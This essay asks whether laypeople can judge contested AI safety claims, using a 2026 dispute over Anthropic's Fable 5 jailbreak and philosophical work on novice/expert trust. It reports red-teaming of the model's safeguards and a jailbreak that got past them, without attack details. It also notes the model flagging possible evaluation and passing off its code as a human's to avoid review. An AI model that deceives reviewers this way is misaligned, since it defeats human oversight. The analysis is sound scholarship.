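# Can laypeople be equipped to judge contested safety claims made by AI companies?

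## What a contested safety claim is and what judging it well means

Companies that build large AI models make safety claims, which are public statements about what the models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and how much danger remains. A safety claim is contested when informed outsiders dispute it, whether they are academics, security researchers, government testers or a rival firm. Most of the people who have to live with the answer, or vote or legislate on it, are laypeople, meaning they have no training in the relevant field. To study whether laypeople can judge expert disputes, researchers have tried out lessons, presented non-experts with opposing advisers, and brought randomly chosen citizens together for days of hearings. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what kind of statement laypeople are judging and what would count as judging it well. A dispute from June 2026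 is a good starting point for both questions.

### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security holes in software for general release. On 9 June it launched a successor in two versions. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra classifiers, went to everyone. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that check for risky requests, for instance about hacking or biology, and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use".

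A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks nearly everything the safeguards block, while a narrow one unlocks a particular kind of answer. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reconstructs the next twenty-four hours. At least five other companies also called officials. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government rang at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details.

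The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said a narrow jailbreak had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials told reporters that the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of the Mythos version. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable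 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relayed the view of David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, that one can hardly call a bypass to a cyberweapon anything other than serious. Sacks also wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone had said Amodei was out of reach at a wellness retreat.

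Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received a copy of Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restriction, as Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely good at it. These opinions carry weight, but Anthropic chose who got to read the report, and security professionals were themselves losing a tool.

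Some expert opinion also supported the government. The National Security Agency examined Amazon's findings and concluded that the guardrails could be removed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made probably the best argument for intervening: Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if they come off easily, the public version is dangerous too. That argument depends on how easily the safeguards can be removed.

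On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also said that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The post disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. According to the post, every other model Anthropic tried, including eight it named, could write the same demonstration.

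A member of the public who followed all this closely could read the launch post, the technical report that came with it, the statements from both sides, the open letter and, from 16 June, the text of the Commerce letter, which Bloomberg published. The Commerce letter was of limited help because it relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out, did not explain which such uses the models made possible.

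The most important evidence was not public. Outsiders knew Amazon's report only through descriptions from people who had a copy, and they did not have the NSA's review or the findings of the other companies that called. Officials reportedly also suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, but Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Reporters could not establish what Anthropic had done to earn the partial clearance of 26 June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026; Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

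The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards directly. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. But officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public had only the company's word for what the government's testers thought. Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) came out on the day the controls ended. Fable 5 was also off for more than two weeks, so ordinary users could not try it for themselves during that time.

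### Five types of claim and who holds the evidence

A system card is the technical report that a developer releases with a model. It covers the tests the developer ran, the model's abilities, the safeguards and the known risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. It includes findings from outside testers, but Anthropic wrote it and chose most of the tests.

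Many of the results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, marked in a fixed way, used to compare models. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 45.7% for Opus 4.8. Such scores are less reliable than they look. In one of Anthropic's benchmarks, the model under test has to make a small language model train faster, and its score is the speedup it achieves. The company discovered that past runs had used whatever type of processor was free, which a reader of the earlier system card could not have spotted. When it repeated the test on a single type, the speedup achieved by an older model, Opus 4.7, rose from about 35 times to about 51 times.

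It helps to sort safety claims by what would settle them. There are five types.

Claims about ability are the most straightforward. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. To settle a claim like this, someone other than the developer has to run the model without safeguards on tasks the developer did not pick. Anthropic decides who may do that. It gave early versions to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found Mythos 5 roughly level with the older Mythos Preview. Both got all the way through one simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 never succeeded. These results are more modest than the launch post's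 claim of the "strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", although the institute warned that its simulations are small and have no human defenders.

Claims that a model *cannot* do something are much harder to settle, since a failure may only mean the tester did not try hard enough. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

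Safeguard claims have the same problem, because they are nearly always claims that something has not happened. Anthropic said at launch that an outside bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding flaws) had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A single success would refute this claim, but failures support it only in proportion to the skill and freedom of the attackers, and Anthropic and the testers it engaged hold the records of who tried what. The system card shows that most of that effort, around 100,000 attempts, was directed at Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards. Fable 5 itself faced about 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface. The UK institute's testers needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single hacking questions, and about two more days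 to extend it to some multi-step tasks. Anthropic disclosed all of this, and the launch post does mention that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. But someone who read only the sentence about 1,000 hours would form too favourable a view of the safeguards.

Other claims concern the model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. At launch, for example, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Evidence for or against this claim could come from a large sample of real use and from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use. Anthropic has such a sample, at least of its own staff's work with the model, but it is doubtful that anyone has such tests. The company found that Mythos 5 remarked more often during testing that it might be under evaluation,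 but concluded that this probably did not undermine the overall result. Outsiders can only accept or reject that conclusion. The system card also describes individual lapses, including one in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

Claims about the overall level of risk build on all of these. Anthropic rates the risk that its models' own misaligned actions lead to significant harm as "very low". The system card's summary originally had "low", and on 25 June Anthropic corrected it to match the main text. The summary gives no number for either phrase, so a reader cannot tell how big the correction was. No single test could settle a claim like this. Judging it would take a list of the ways harm could come about, an estimate for each, and ideally some years of experience to compare the estimates with. Nobody has all the evidence for this type of claim.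 Anthropic has more than anyone else, but it acknowledges that it has a limited view of how governments use its models.

The last type of claim is about what the company has done or promises to do. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days and promised not to train models on it. Its access and deletion logs would show whether it keeps that promise, but an outsider could see them only through something like a third-party audit. Sacks's charge that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is also about conduct, and the evidence for it is whatever record the two sides kept of their phone calls. Some conduct leaves a public trail. Anthropic first said that users would not be able to see Fable 5's limits on helping to build rival AI models, then dropped the plan to hide them after an outcry, as the Center for AI Safety recounted. The system card's list of changes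 for 11 June records the rewrite. Anyone patient enough to compare dated documents can check this without technical training.

### The factual part and the value part

Most safety claims mix a factual question with a question about values. The factual question is how likely harm is and how large it would be. The question about values is how much risk is acceptable, and in exchange for what.

In the June dispute, whether weaker models could produce the same results as the jailbroken Fable 5 was a question of fact, but whether a narrow jailbreak justifies recalling a product is at least partly a question of values. Better testing would not have settled that second question. Anthropic objected that hundreds of millions of people had the model, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop all new releases. Even if every fact Anthropic asserted was correct, a reasonable person could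 still hold that a company that has called its own technology dangerous should withdraw it at the first sign of a leak and investigate afterwards. Someone who accepted the officials' facts could likewise think that defenders gain more from such a model than attackers do, and that the order did more harm than good.

Deciding how strict to make the classifiers involves both parts. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also blocks more honest programmers. At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic conceded that some of those requests were harmless. The classifier it added in June flags harmless coding requests more often. Engineers can measure how many more honest requests are blocked for each extra attack stopped, but their training gives them no special authority over whether that trade is worth making. Anthropic has since moved the line, stating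 in the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, that the safeguards will allow some searching for vulnerabilities, the sort of activity at the centre of the June dispute.

In its post of 30 June Anthropic observed that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

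- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could get hold of it

All four are factual, at least in principle. Sacks and Amodei could have used a scale like this to argue about a number, though it would not have determined which number calls for switching a model off.

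Laypeople need no training to judge the value part of a safety claim, and an expert's vote on it should count for no more than theirs. They do need help with the factual part, but the two parts are rarely stated separately. "Safe for general use", "serious" and "very low" each contain both an estimate and a verdict on that estimate, and a layperson who defers to an expert on the estimate can easily end up deferring on the verdict as well. One rough way to separate the two is to ask what observations would change each side's mind, since any disagreement that would survive all the observations is about values.

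### Accuracy, discernment and calibration

Judgments about the factual part of a claim can be right or wrong, so researchers can measure how well people do. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of judgments that are right. Accuracy alone can mislead, because if 18 of 20 claims are true, a reader who believes all of them scores 90% without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

Discernment avoids this. It is the share of true claims a person accepts minus the share of false claims they accept. Someone who accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, someone who rejects everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

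An invented example shows why the measure matters for teaching. A reader sees 10 true and 10 false safety claims and accepts 7 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. The reader's discernment is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The reader then takes either lesson A or lesson B.

| | True claims accepted (of 10) | False claims accepted (of 10) | All claims accepted (of 20) | Discernment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
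| Before any lesson | 7 | 5 | 12 | 0.2 | 60% |
| After lesson A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 60% |
| After lesson B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 70% |

After lesson A, the reader accepts two fewer false claims but also rejects two more true ones. The reader has only become more suspicious, so discernment stays at 0.2. After lesson B, the reader also accepts two fewer false claims but still accepts all seven true ones, so discernment doubles to 0.4. An experimenter who tested the reader only on false claims would see a drop from 5 to 3 in both cases and would rate the lessons equal.

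(With equal numbers of true and false claims, accuracy is just half of one plus the discernment score, which is why the last two columns of the table move together. With unequal numbers they can come apart, as with the reader who believes everything.)

Someone could still prefer lesson A to no lesson if they thought believing a false assurance of safety was much worse than doubting a true one. The reader makes eight mistakes either way, but after the lesson they believe two fewer false assurances and doubt two more true ones. Preferring that result is a value judgment about which mistakes are worse, and the reader has become no better at telling true claims from false ones. Wariness can also do harm, because people who disbelieve every company statement will disbelieve a company that correctly warns that its model is dangerous.

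Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of each of many judgments, about 80% of them should turn out correct. The reader in the example is right 60% of the time before any lesson, so feeling 60% sure of each judgment would be good calibration, and feeling 90% sure would be overconfidence by 30 percentage points. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to all twenty claims can be perfectly calibrated without telling true claims from false ones. But a layperson who can't settle a claim can at least recognize that and hold the opinion tentatively or look for help.

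All three measures need an answer key, which doesn't exist while a claim is still in dispute. Experimenters therefore have to use claims whose answers are already known, which are probably easier to judge, or at least different. During the dispute itself, we can ask only that people's confidence follow the evidence. On the evening of 12 June, the public had a company's statement on one side and an unexplained order on the other, and near-certainty in either direction was hard to justify. By 1 July, the claim that weaker models could do the same things deserved a good deal more confidence, because Anthropic had named the models and the security experts behind the open letter had made the same point. The lifting of the order added little evidence, since Anthropic had changed the safeguards in the meantime. Outsiders had hardly more evidence about whether Amodei had refused to fix the flaw than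 they'd had on the first weekend.

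## Theory: can a non-expert tell which expert to believe?

A layperson who cannot test a safety claim can still ask who is making it and whether that person deserves belief. Judging the source instead of the claim is called second-order assessment. Socrates raises the difficulty of doing this in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The modern discussion mostly starts from *Experts* (2001), in which Goldman asked what a layperson should do when two apparent experts contradict each other.

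### Two experts and one novice

Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust the ones they have, and can't become an expert before they need an answer. So they can't judge experts the way scientists judge each other, by comparing a colleague's answers with their own. Similarly, a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. The question is whether novices can make comparable checks on experts, whose advantage is years of training.

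The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that lay trust in experts is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons and could not assess them anyway. At one point he wrote "at least partially blind", but he then dropped the qualification. He still thought laypeople could gain knowledge by trusting a reliable expert. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, quotes a passage in which he held that it is sometimes rational to accept passively what an authority gives us to believe. That advice does not help a layperson choose between two authorities who disagree.

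Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have good reasons to think that the expert has some. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you have much less reason to believe them, even though you may have learned nothing about the cars that went by.

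### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose an AI company says its new model's safeguards are adequate, and an outside researcher says they are not. Goldman lists five things a novice might look at when experts disagree: how the experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, how experts on expertise rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

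Most of the premises in such an argument are esoteric, Goldman's word for statements that only experts can judge. A layperson can rarely follow all the reasoning, but can watch how each side responds to the other. If the researcher answers each of the company's points and the company never answers the researcher's, that is some sign that the researcher knows more. In the dispute over Fable 5, this test would have favoured Anthropic over the government, because Anthropic eventually named weaker models that could do the same things, while the government gave hardly any details. But governments keep quiet when their evidence is secret, and companies keep quiet when the details would help attackers, so silence is a poor sign of ignorance in this field. Quick, polished answers are an even less reliable sign of expertise. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them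 too, and a large company can hire such people.

Agreement among other experts looks like a more promising guide, but many of the people who know most about a model work for the company that built it, or for a rival that makes similar claims about its own models. They see the same internal tests and have a similar stake in the answer. When most specialists work for the companies, the majority view largely reflects who employs them. Critics may have a milder version of this problem if they share funders, teachers and a few influential authors. Goldman thinks such shared influence is common in every field, because two experts who have never met may both have got their view from a third.

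A novice who can't rate the experts could ask someone who can. Credentials are the everyday version of this, since a doctorate means that other experts once judged its holder competent. Credentials expose some impostors, but both sides in AI disputes usually have credentials. Only the companies can provide the most impressive one, experience building the largest models. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute are closer to what Goldman had in mind. But they mostly evaluate models, not experts, and a layperson who wonders whether to trust the institute faces the original problem again.

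An expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. Part of that gap could be innocent, for instance if companies mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, but it is too large to ignore. An AI company has a direct interest in calling its own product safe. But rivals want customers, campaigners want donations and security researchers want reputations, so checking interests often discredits both sides a little and doesn't help the novice choose between them. It is most useful when someone speaks against their own interest. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic when it reported the jailbreak, so its report is harder to dismiss as self-serving, although a layperson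 can hardly know all of Amazon's interests. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to notice. For example, a research community that needs funding may habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders, who have little chance of telling.

Goldman thinks that past track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check an expert's old answers without knowing the subject, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. People with a proven record can then vouch for their students and colleagues, so a few checked records can support trust in many more people.

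Track records help laypeople judge AI claims that time settles quickly, such as a company's claim that a new safeguard will hold for the next six months, or a critic's that the next model will be able to do a particular task. They fail for claims about rare disasters. Suppose the company puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the critic puts it at 1%. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is about 99.5% on the company's figure and 95% on the critic's, so five such years would barely favour the company. Track records also go out of date when the models and their safeguards change every few months. Much AI testing also has a problem that Grundmann describes in *Experts*: scientists confirm many predictions in their own laboratories, with results that laypeople often could not understand.

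### How far another voice should move a belief

It is possible to be more exact about what a source's word is worth. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% belief means odds of 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing this if it is false)

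The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

In an invented example, a layperson is 50% confident that a model is safe. The company would say "safe" with probability 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.80 if it isn't. An independent evaluator would say "safe" with probability 0.90 if it is and 0.20 if it isn't. A habitual critic would say "unsafe" with probability 0.90 if the model is unsafe and 0.75 if it is safe. All three always say either "safe" or "unsafe".

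| What the layperson hears | Odds that the model is safe | Belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Company: "safe" | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19 | 54% |
| One independent evaluator: "safe" | 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5 | 82% |
| Two independent evaluators: "safe" | 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 | 95% |
| One evaluator, and someone who repeats the evaluator: "safe" | 4.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 82% |
| Company: "safe"; independent evaluator: "unsafe" | 1.19 × (0.10 ÷ 0.80) = 0.15 | 13% |
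| Company: "safe"; habitual critic: "unsafe" | 1.19 × (0.75 ÷ 0.90) = 0.99 | 50% |

The company's assurance has little effect because the company would probably give it either way. If the company said "unsafe", the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, and the layperson's belief would fall from 50% to 20%. The company's admission is therefore much stronger evidence than its assurance. In the last row of the table, each party nearly always gives the same answer regardless of the truth, so their statements cancel out and the layperson's belief barely changes.

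The repeater adds nothing, and Goldman gives a general proof of why. The chance that two sources both say "safe" is the chance that the first says it, multiplied by the chance that the second says it given that the first has. A blind follower agrees with probability 1 whether the first source is right or wrong, so the follower's likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1. Someone who agrees with the first source only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if that figure is the same whether the first source is right or wrong. A second source adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. An evaluator who read the first report and reran some of its tests might agree 95% of the time if the report is right and 60% if it is wrong. That evaluator's agreement would raise the 82% to about 88%, compared with 95% for a fully independent source.

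A layperson who mistakes repeated claims for independent ones can become overconfident. Suppose ten of the company's researchers say that the model is safe, and the layperson treats them as ten separate sources, each with the company's ratio of 1.19. The layperson's belief that the model is safe rises from 50% to about 85%, higher than a single independent evaluator would raise it. If the ten are just repeating the company's position, the belief should rise only to 54%.

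Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle, that a dependent opinion is worthless, holds in general. He argues that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples (a guru with slavish followers, and a rumour that spreads) are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the greater number of experts. He also grants that the principle points towards something true, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades, where people who decide one after another copy those before them.

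An example in Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows how someone who follows another person's view might still add evidence. In it, you are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems that Chad's answer shouldn't count, but Barnett reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's reply that this depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is evidence about Beth. In the same way, someone unsure how good an evaluator is can take some reassurance if a careful second laboratory chose to rely on it.

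This seems to limit Goldman's principle more than it refutes it. Goldman allows that a second expert who listens critically to the first adds support, and a follower who chooses carefully whom to follow is more likely to agree with a right answer than a wrong one. There may be fewer blind followers than his examples suggest. Barnett defends a version of the principle based on predictability. If you could have known for certain in advance that a group would agree, the agreement is worth only as much as one member's opinion. He imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions who tell it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the two methods disagree about a chicken, the millions together deserve no more weight than the one person.

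Agreement about an AI system is weaker evidence when it rests on a shared source. If five laboratories run the same public benchmark and get the same score, that is roughly one result, plus some assurance that nobody made a mistake. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the same open letter about Fable 5, and most of them had presumably not seen Amazon's report. Their agreement is some evidence, because each of them had to decide whether to sign, but it is far weaker than 150 separate examinations of the evidence would be.

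### Democratic legitimacy without a consensus

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, applied second-order assessment to politics. Good policy on technical matters has to follow the science, but in a democracy, citizens who can't judge the science also have to see the policy as legitimate. Anderson argues that the two demands are compatible as long as citizens can judge who is trustworthy and whether the trustworthy agree. Her standard for citizens is deliberately low, requiring only a high-school education, an internet connection, and a look at the first few search results and the prominent links from them.

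She asks this citizen to assess expertise, honesty and responsibility. She ranks expertise on an eight-level scale that runs from laypeople, through people with science degrees in other fields, to the leading researchers in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading statistics and misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data without good reason, going to the press before making the case to other experts, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. Anderson thinks laypeople can spot this last sign without knowing the subject. In her example, someone denies that transitional fossils exist, a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim.

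Anderson's test case is climate change. In 2011, a citizen starting from Wikipedia could quickly find a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. Organizers of a petition on the other side claimed 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 signatories claimed a doctorate in a relevant subject. Anderson calls this research easy, and on climate it probably was. Yet in a 2010 poll, 48% of Americans thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated. She concludes that citizens can judge experts but are often not inclined to, and she blames misleading news coverage, political segregation and people's tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit their values.

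One experiment she cites suggests that ability and disposition are hard to separate. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors, so participants did not have to search for the credentials themselves. When an author warned of high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called the author a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors described the risk as low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

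A more serious problem for AI is that Anderson's argument depends on a consensus. She says that before one exists "the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment". Contested safety claims are, by definition, disputed by informed outsiders, and the signs of consensus she recommends (reviews of the literature, surveys of experts, reports by national academies) take years to produce. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. Her other tests also work less well here, because much of the evidence about a particular model is in system cards and confidential reports, not in journals, and many of the people on the top rungs of the ladder are company employees. A company may have a good reason for refusing to publish the details of a jailbreak, but a layperson can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse.

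Suspending judgment also gives little guidance when a decision can't wait. A citizen could leave open whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, but on 12 June the model had to be either on or off, and Anderson's argument doesn't cover decisions like that.

Citizens who can't tell which side is right may still be able to tell that the experts disagree, and can then decide what should happen in the meantime, which is largely a question of values. Legitimacy could then come from the public's choice of a rule for unsettled cases. This is easier for citizens than picking the right expert, but they still have to recognise correctly whether a question is unsettled, and people can fake both disagreement and consensus. Anderson describes how American newspapers made a united field look divided by balancing climate scientists with a few dissenters. A company could make its critics look divided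 in the same way, or present its own staff's agreement as the field's.

### Whether the criteria already take expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks the whole project is a mistake. He accepts that Goldman and Anderson have found the right criteria and that people use them. But he denies that the criteria can help someone who truly doesn't know whom to trust, because using them well takes expertise that a novice lacks.

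He expects a well-prepared industry spokesperson to outperform a real expert in a debate every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Independence is difficult to judge because scientists rely on each other. A biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust, and members of a large research team usually can't repeat each other's work. A layperson would have to judge whether experts in a field depend on each other too much, and the right amount varies even between neighbouring specialities. This leaves laypeople with no good way to answer dissenters who complain of groupthink. Interests are also hard to judge, since climate scientists need grants and prestige too, and it takes inside knowledge to see why tobacco money corrupted research in a way that public grants do not.

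Perhaps Levy's best point is about the limits of track records. If your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, when Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique from June, it gave evidence that it can fix a vulnerability once someone has pointed it out. The report doesn't show whether the safeguards were adequate before or are adequate now.

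Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field passes judgment in another, and they generally regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between experts does much the same thing, with even less knowledge to rely on. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also denies that the public is equipped to judge between experts who disagree. Watson is arguing against philosophers who hold that an expert's authority depends partly on whether the public regards that person as an expert.

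On Levy's account, people extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the people it introduces as experts. Viewers of Fox News and readers of *The New York Times* are both responding sensibly to the cues they get. They reach different conclusions because they began by trusting different institutions, and checking credentials more diligently would not make them agree.

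The Bayesian example shows how serious this objection can be. It assumed that the evaluator would pass a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, but in a real dispute the layperson has to get those figures from somewhere. If the evaluator would in fact pass an unsafe model 60% of the time, its approval should raise a 50% belief that the model is safe to only 60%, not 82%. To tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, a layperson has to know a fair amount about testing or trust someone who does.

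Levy would rather change the environment in which novices get information than instruct them. When buyers no longer knew sellers personally, societies developed food laws, trade associations and stock exchanges, which let strangers deal with each other reasonably safely. He wants similar institutions for information, so that the sources people find easiest to trust are also the reliable ones. He admits this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they'd be tempted to abuse.

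### Replies and a division of labour

Levy's argument shows that laypeople are worse at judging experts than other experts are. They may still do better than a coin toss, and under Bayes' rule even a weak signal has some value. Goldman claimed little more than that, and called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, partly because the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. In the June dispute, both sides accepted that a workaround existed, so the factual disagreement was mainly about how much it unlocked, which is a narrower question than whether Fable 5 was safe. But if a well-funded party controls the signals, laypeople who follow them could do worse than a coin toss, so the strength of this reply depends on how honest the signals are.

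The argument is also weaker for new disputes than for long-running ones. Levy says that if track records could settle a dispute, they usually would have done so already, so the disputes that persist are the ones where the criteria fail. This is persuasive about climate change and evolution, where people have repeated the same arguments for decades. It is less persuasive about AI, because companies make new claims with every release and nobody has yet sorted the easy cases from the hard ones. Readers will probably be able to discredit some of these claims by comparing two dated documents or finding out who paid for a test. The criteria should be most useful in the first weeks after a claim is made, provided the relevant facts are public.

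Grundmann, who wrote before Levy's paper appeared, proposes a different solution. He agrees that performance in argument is nearly useless to a layperson and that track records help only in some fields, and he points out that "follow the agreement of experts" is circular advice for someone who can't yet identify the experts. He proposes that laypeople treat members of the scientific community as experts by default and follow the consensus among them, because science at its best selects people through training, open competition and independence from outside motives. The default no longer applies if someone, perhaps a journalist, reveals that a field has broken its own rules.

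Levy could fairly say that this, too, is extended trust, starting from science. That may be a good starting point for medicine or physics, but it fits AI companies less well. They hire very able people and compete fiercely, but research that supports a product launch is not free of outside motives, and outsiders often can't check it. On a strict reading of Grundmann's rule, the layperson should turn to academic and government researchers, who are more independent but often have much less access to the models. Where those researchers have reached no consensus, the rule offers little help.

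Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) argue in *Non experts* that Goldman idealizes novices by assuming they are competent and unbiased, when real novices vary a great deal. They compare his criteria with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people assess messages in everyday life, and find the two much alike. People already give weight to majorities and to a source's past performance, access to information and incentives. This supports Levy's suspicion that few people need to be told about the criteria. But if some people apply them much worse than others, teaching might help the weaker ones, though Levy doubts it. They also observe that nobody had yet systematically studied how novices choose which experts to trust, so philosophers on both sides were partly guessing.

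A last proposal is for experts to provide the information laypeople need for second-order assessment, which is hard partly because laypeople have to find that information themselves. Experts would disclose their qualifications, funding and record, describe the state of opinion in their field, and explain how to check each of these. Science journalists would then verify the information.

In 2015 the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members include renowned scientists, objected that one of the Ebola vaccine trials that the country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved was unsafe. Anderson's ladder would have been little help, because both bodies had relevant expertise and both spoke as institutions, not as individuals whose publications someone could look up. Most people heard about the dispute from radio, television and newspapers, amid rumours that the trials would spread the virus.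 Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place. Disputes between an AI company and a government department present the same difficulty, since the people who did the testing are often anonymous and laypeople can't look up their publications.

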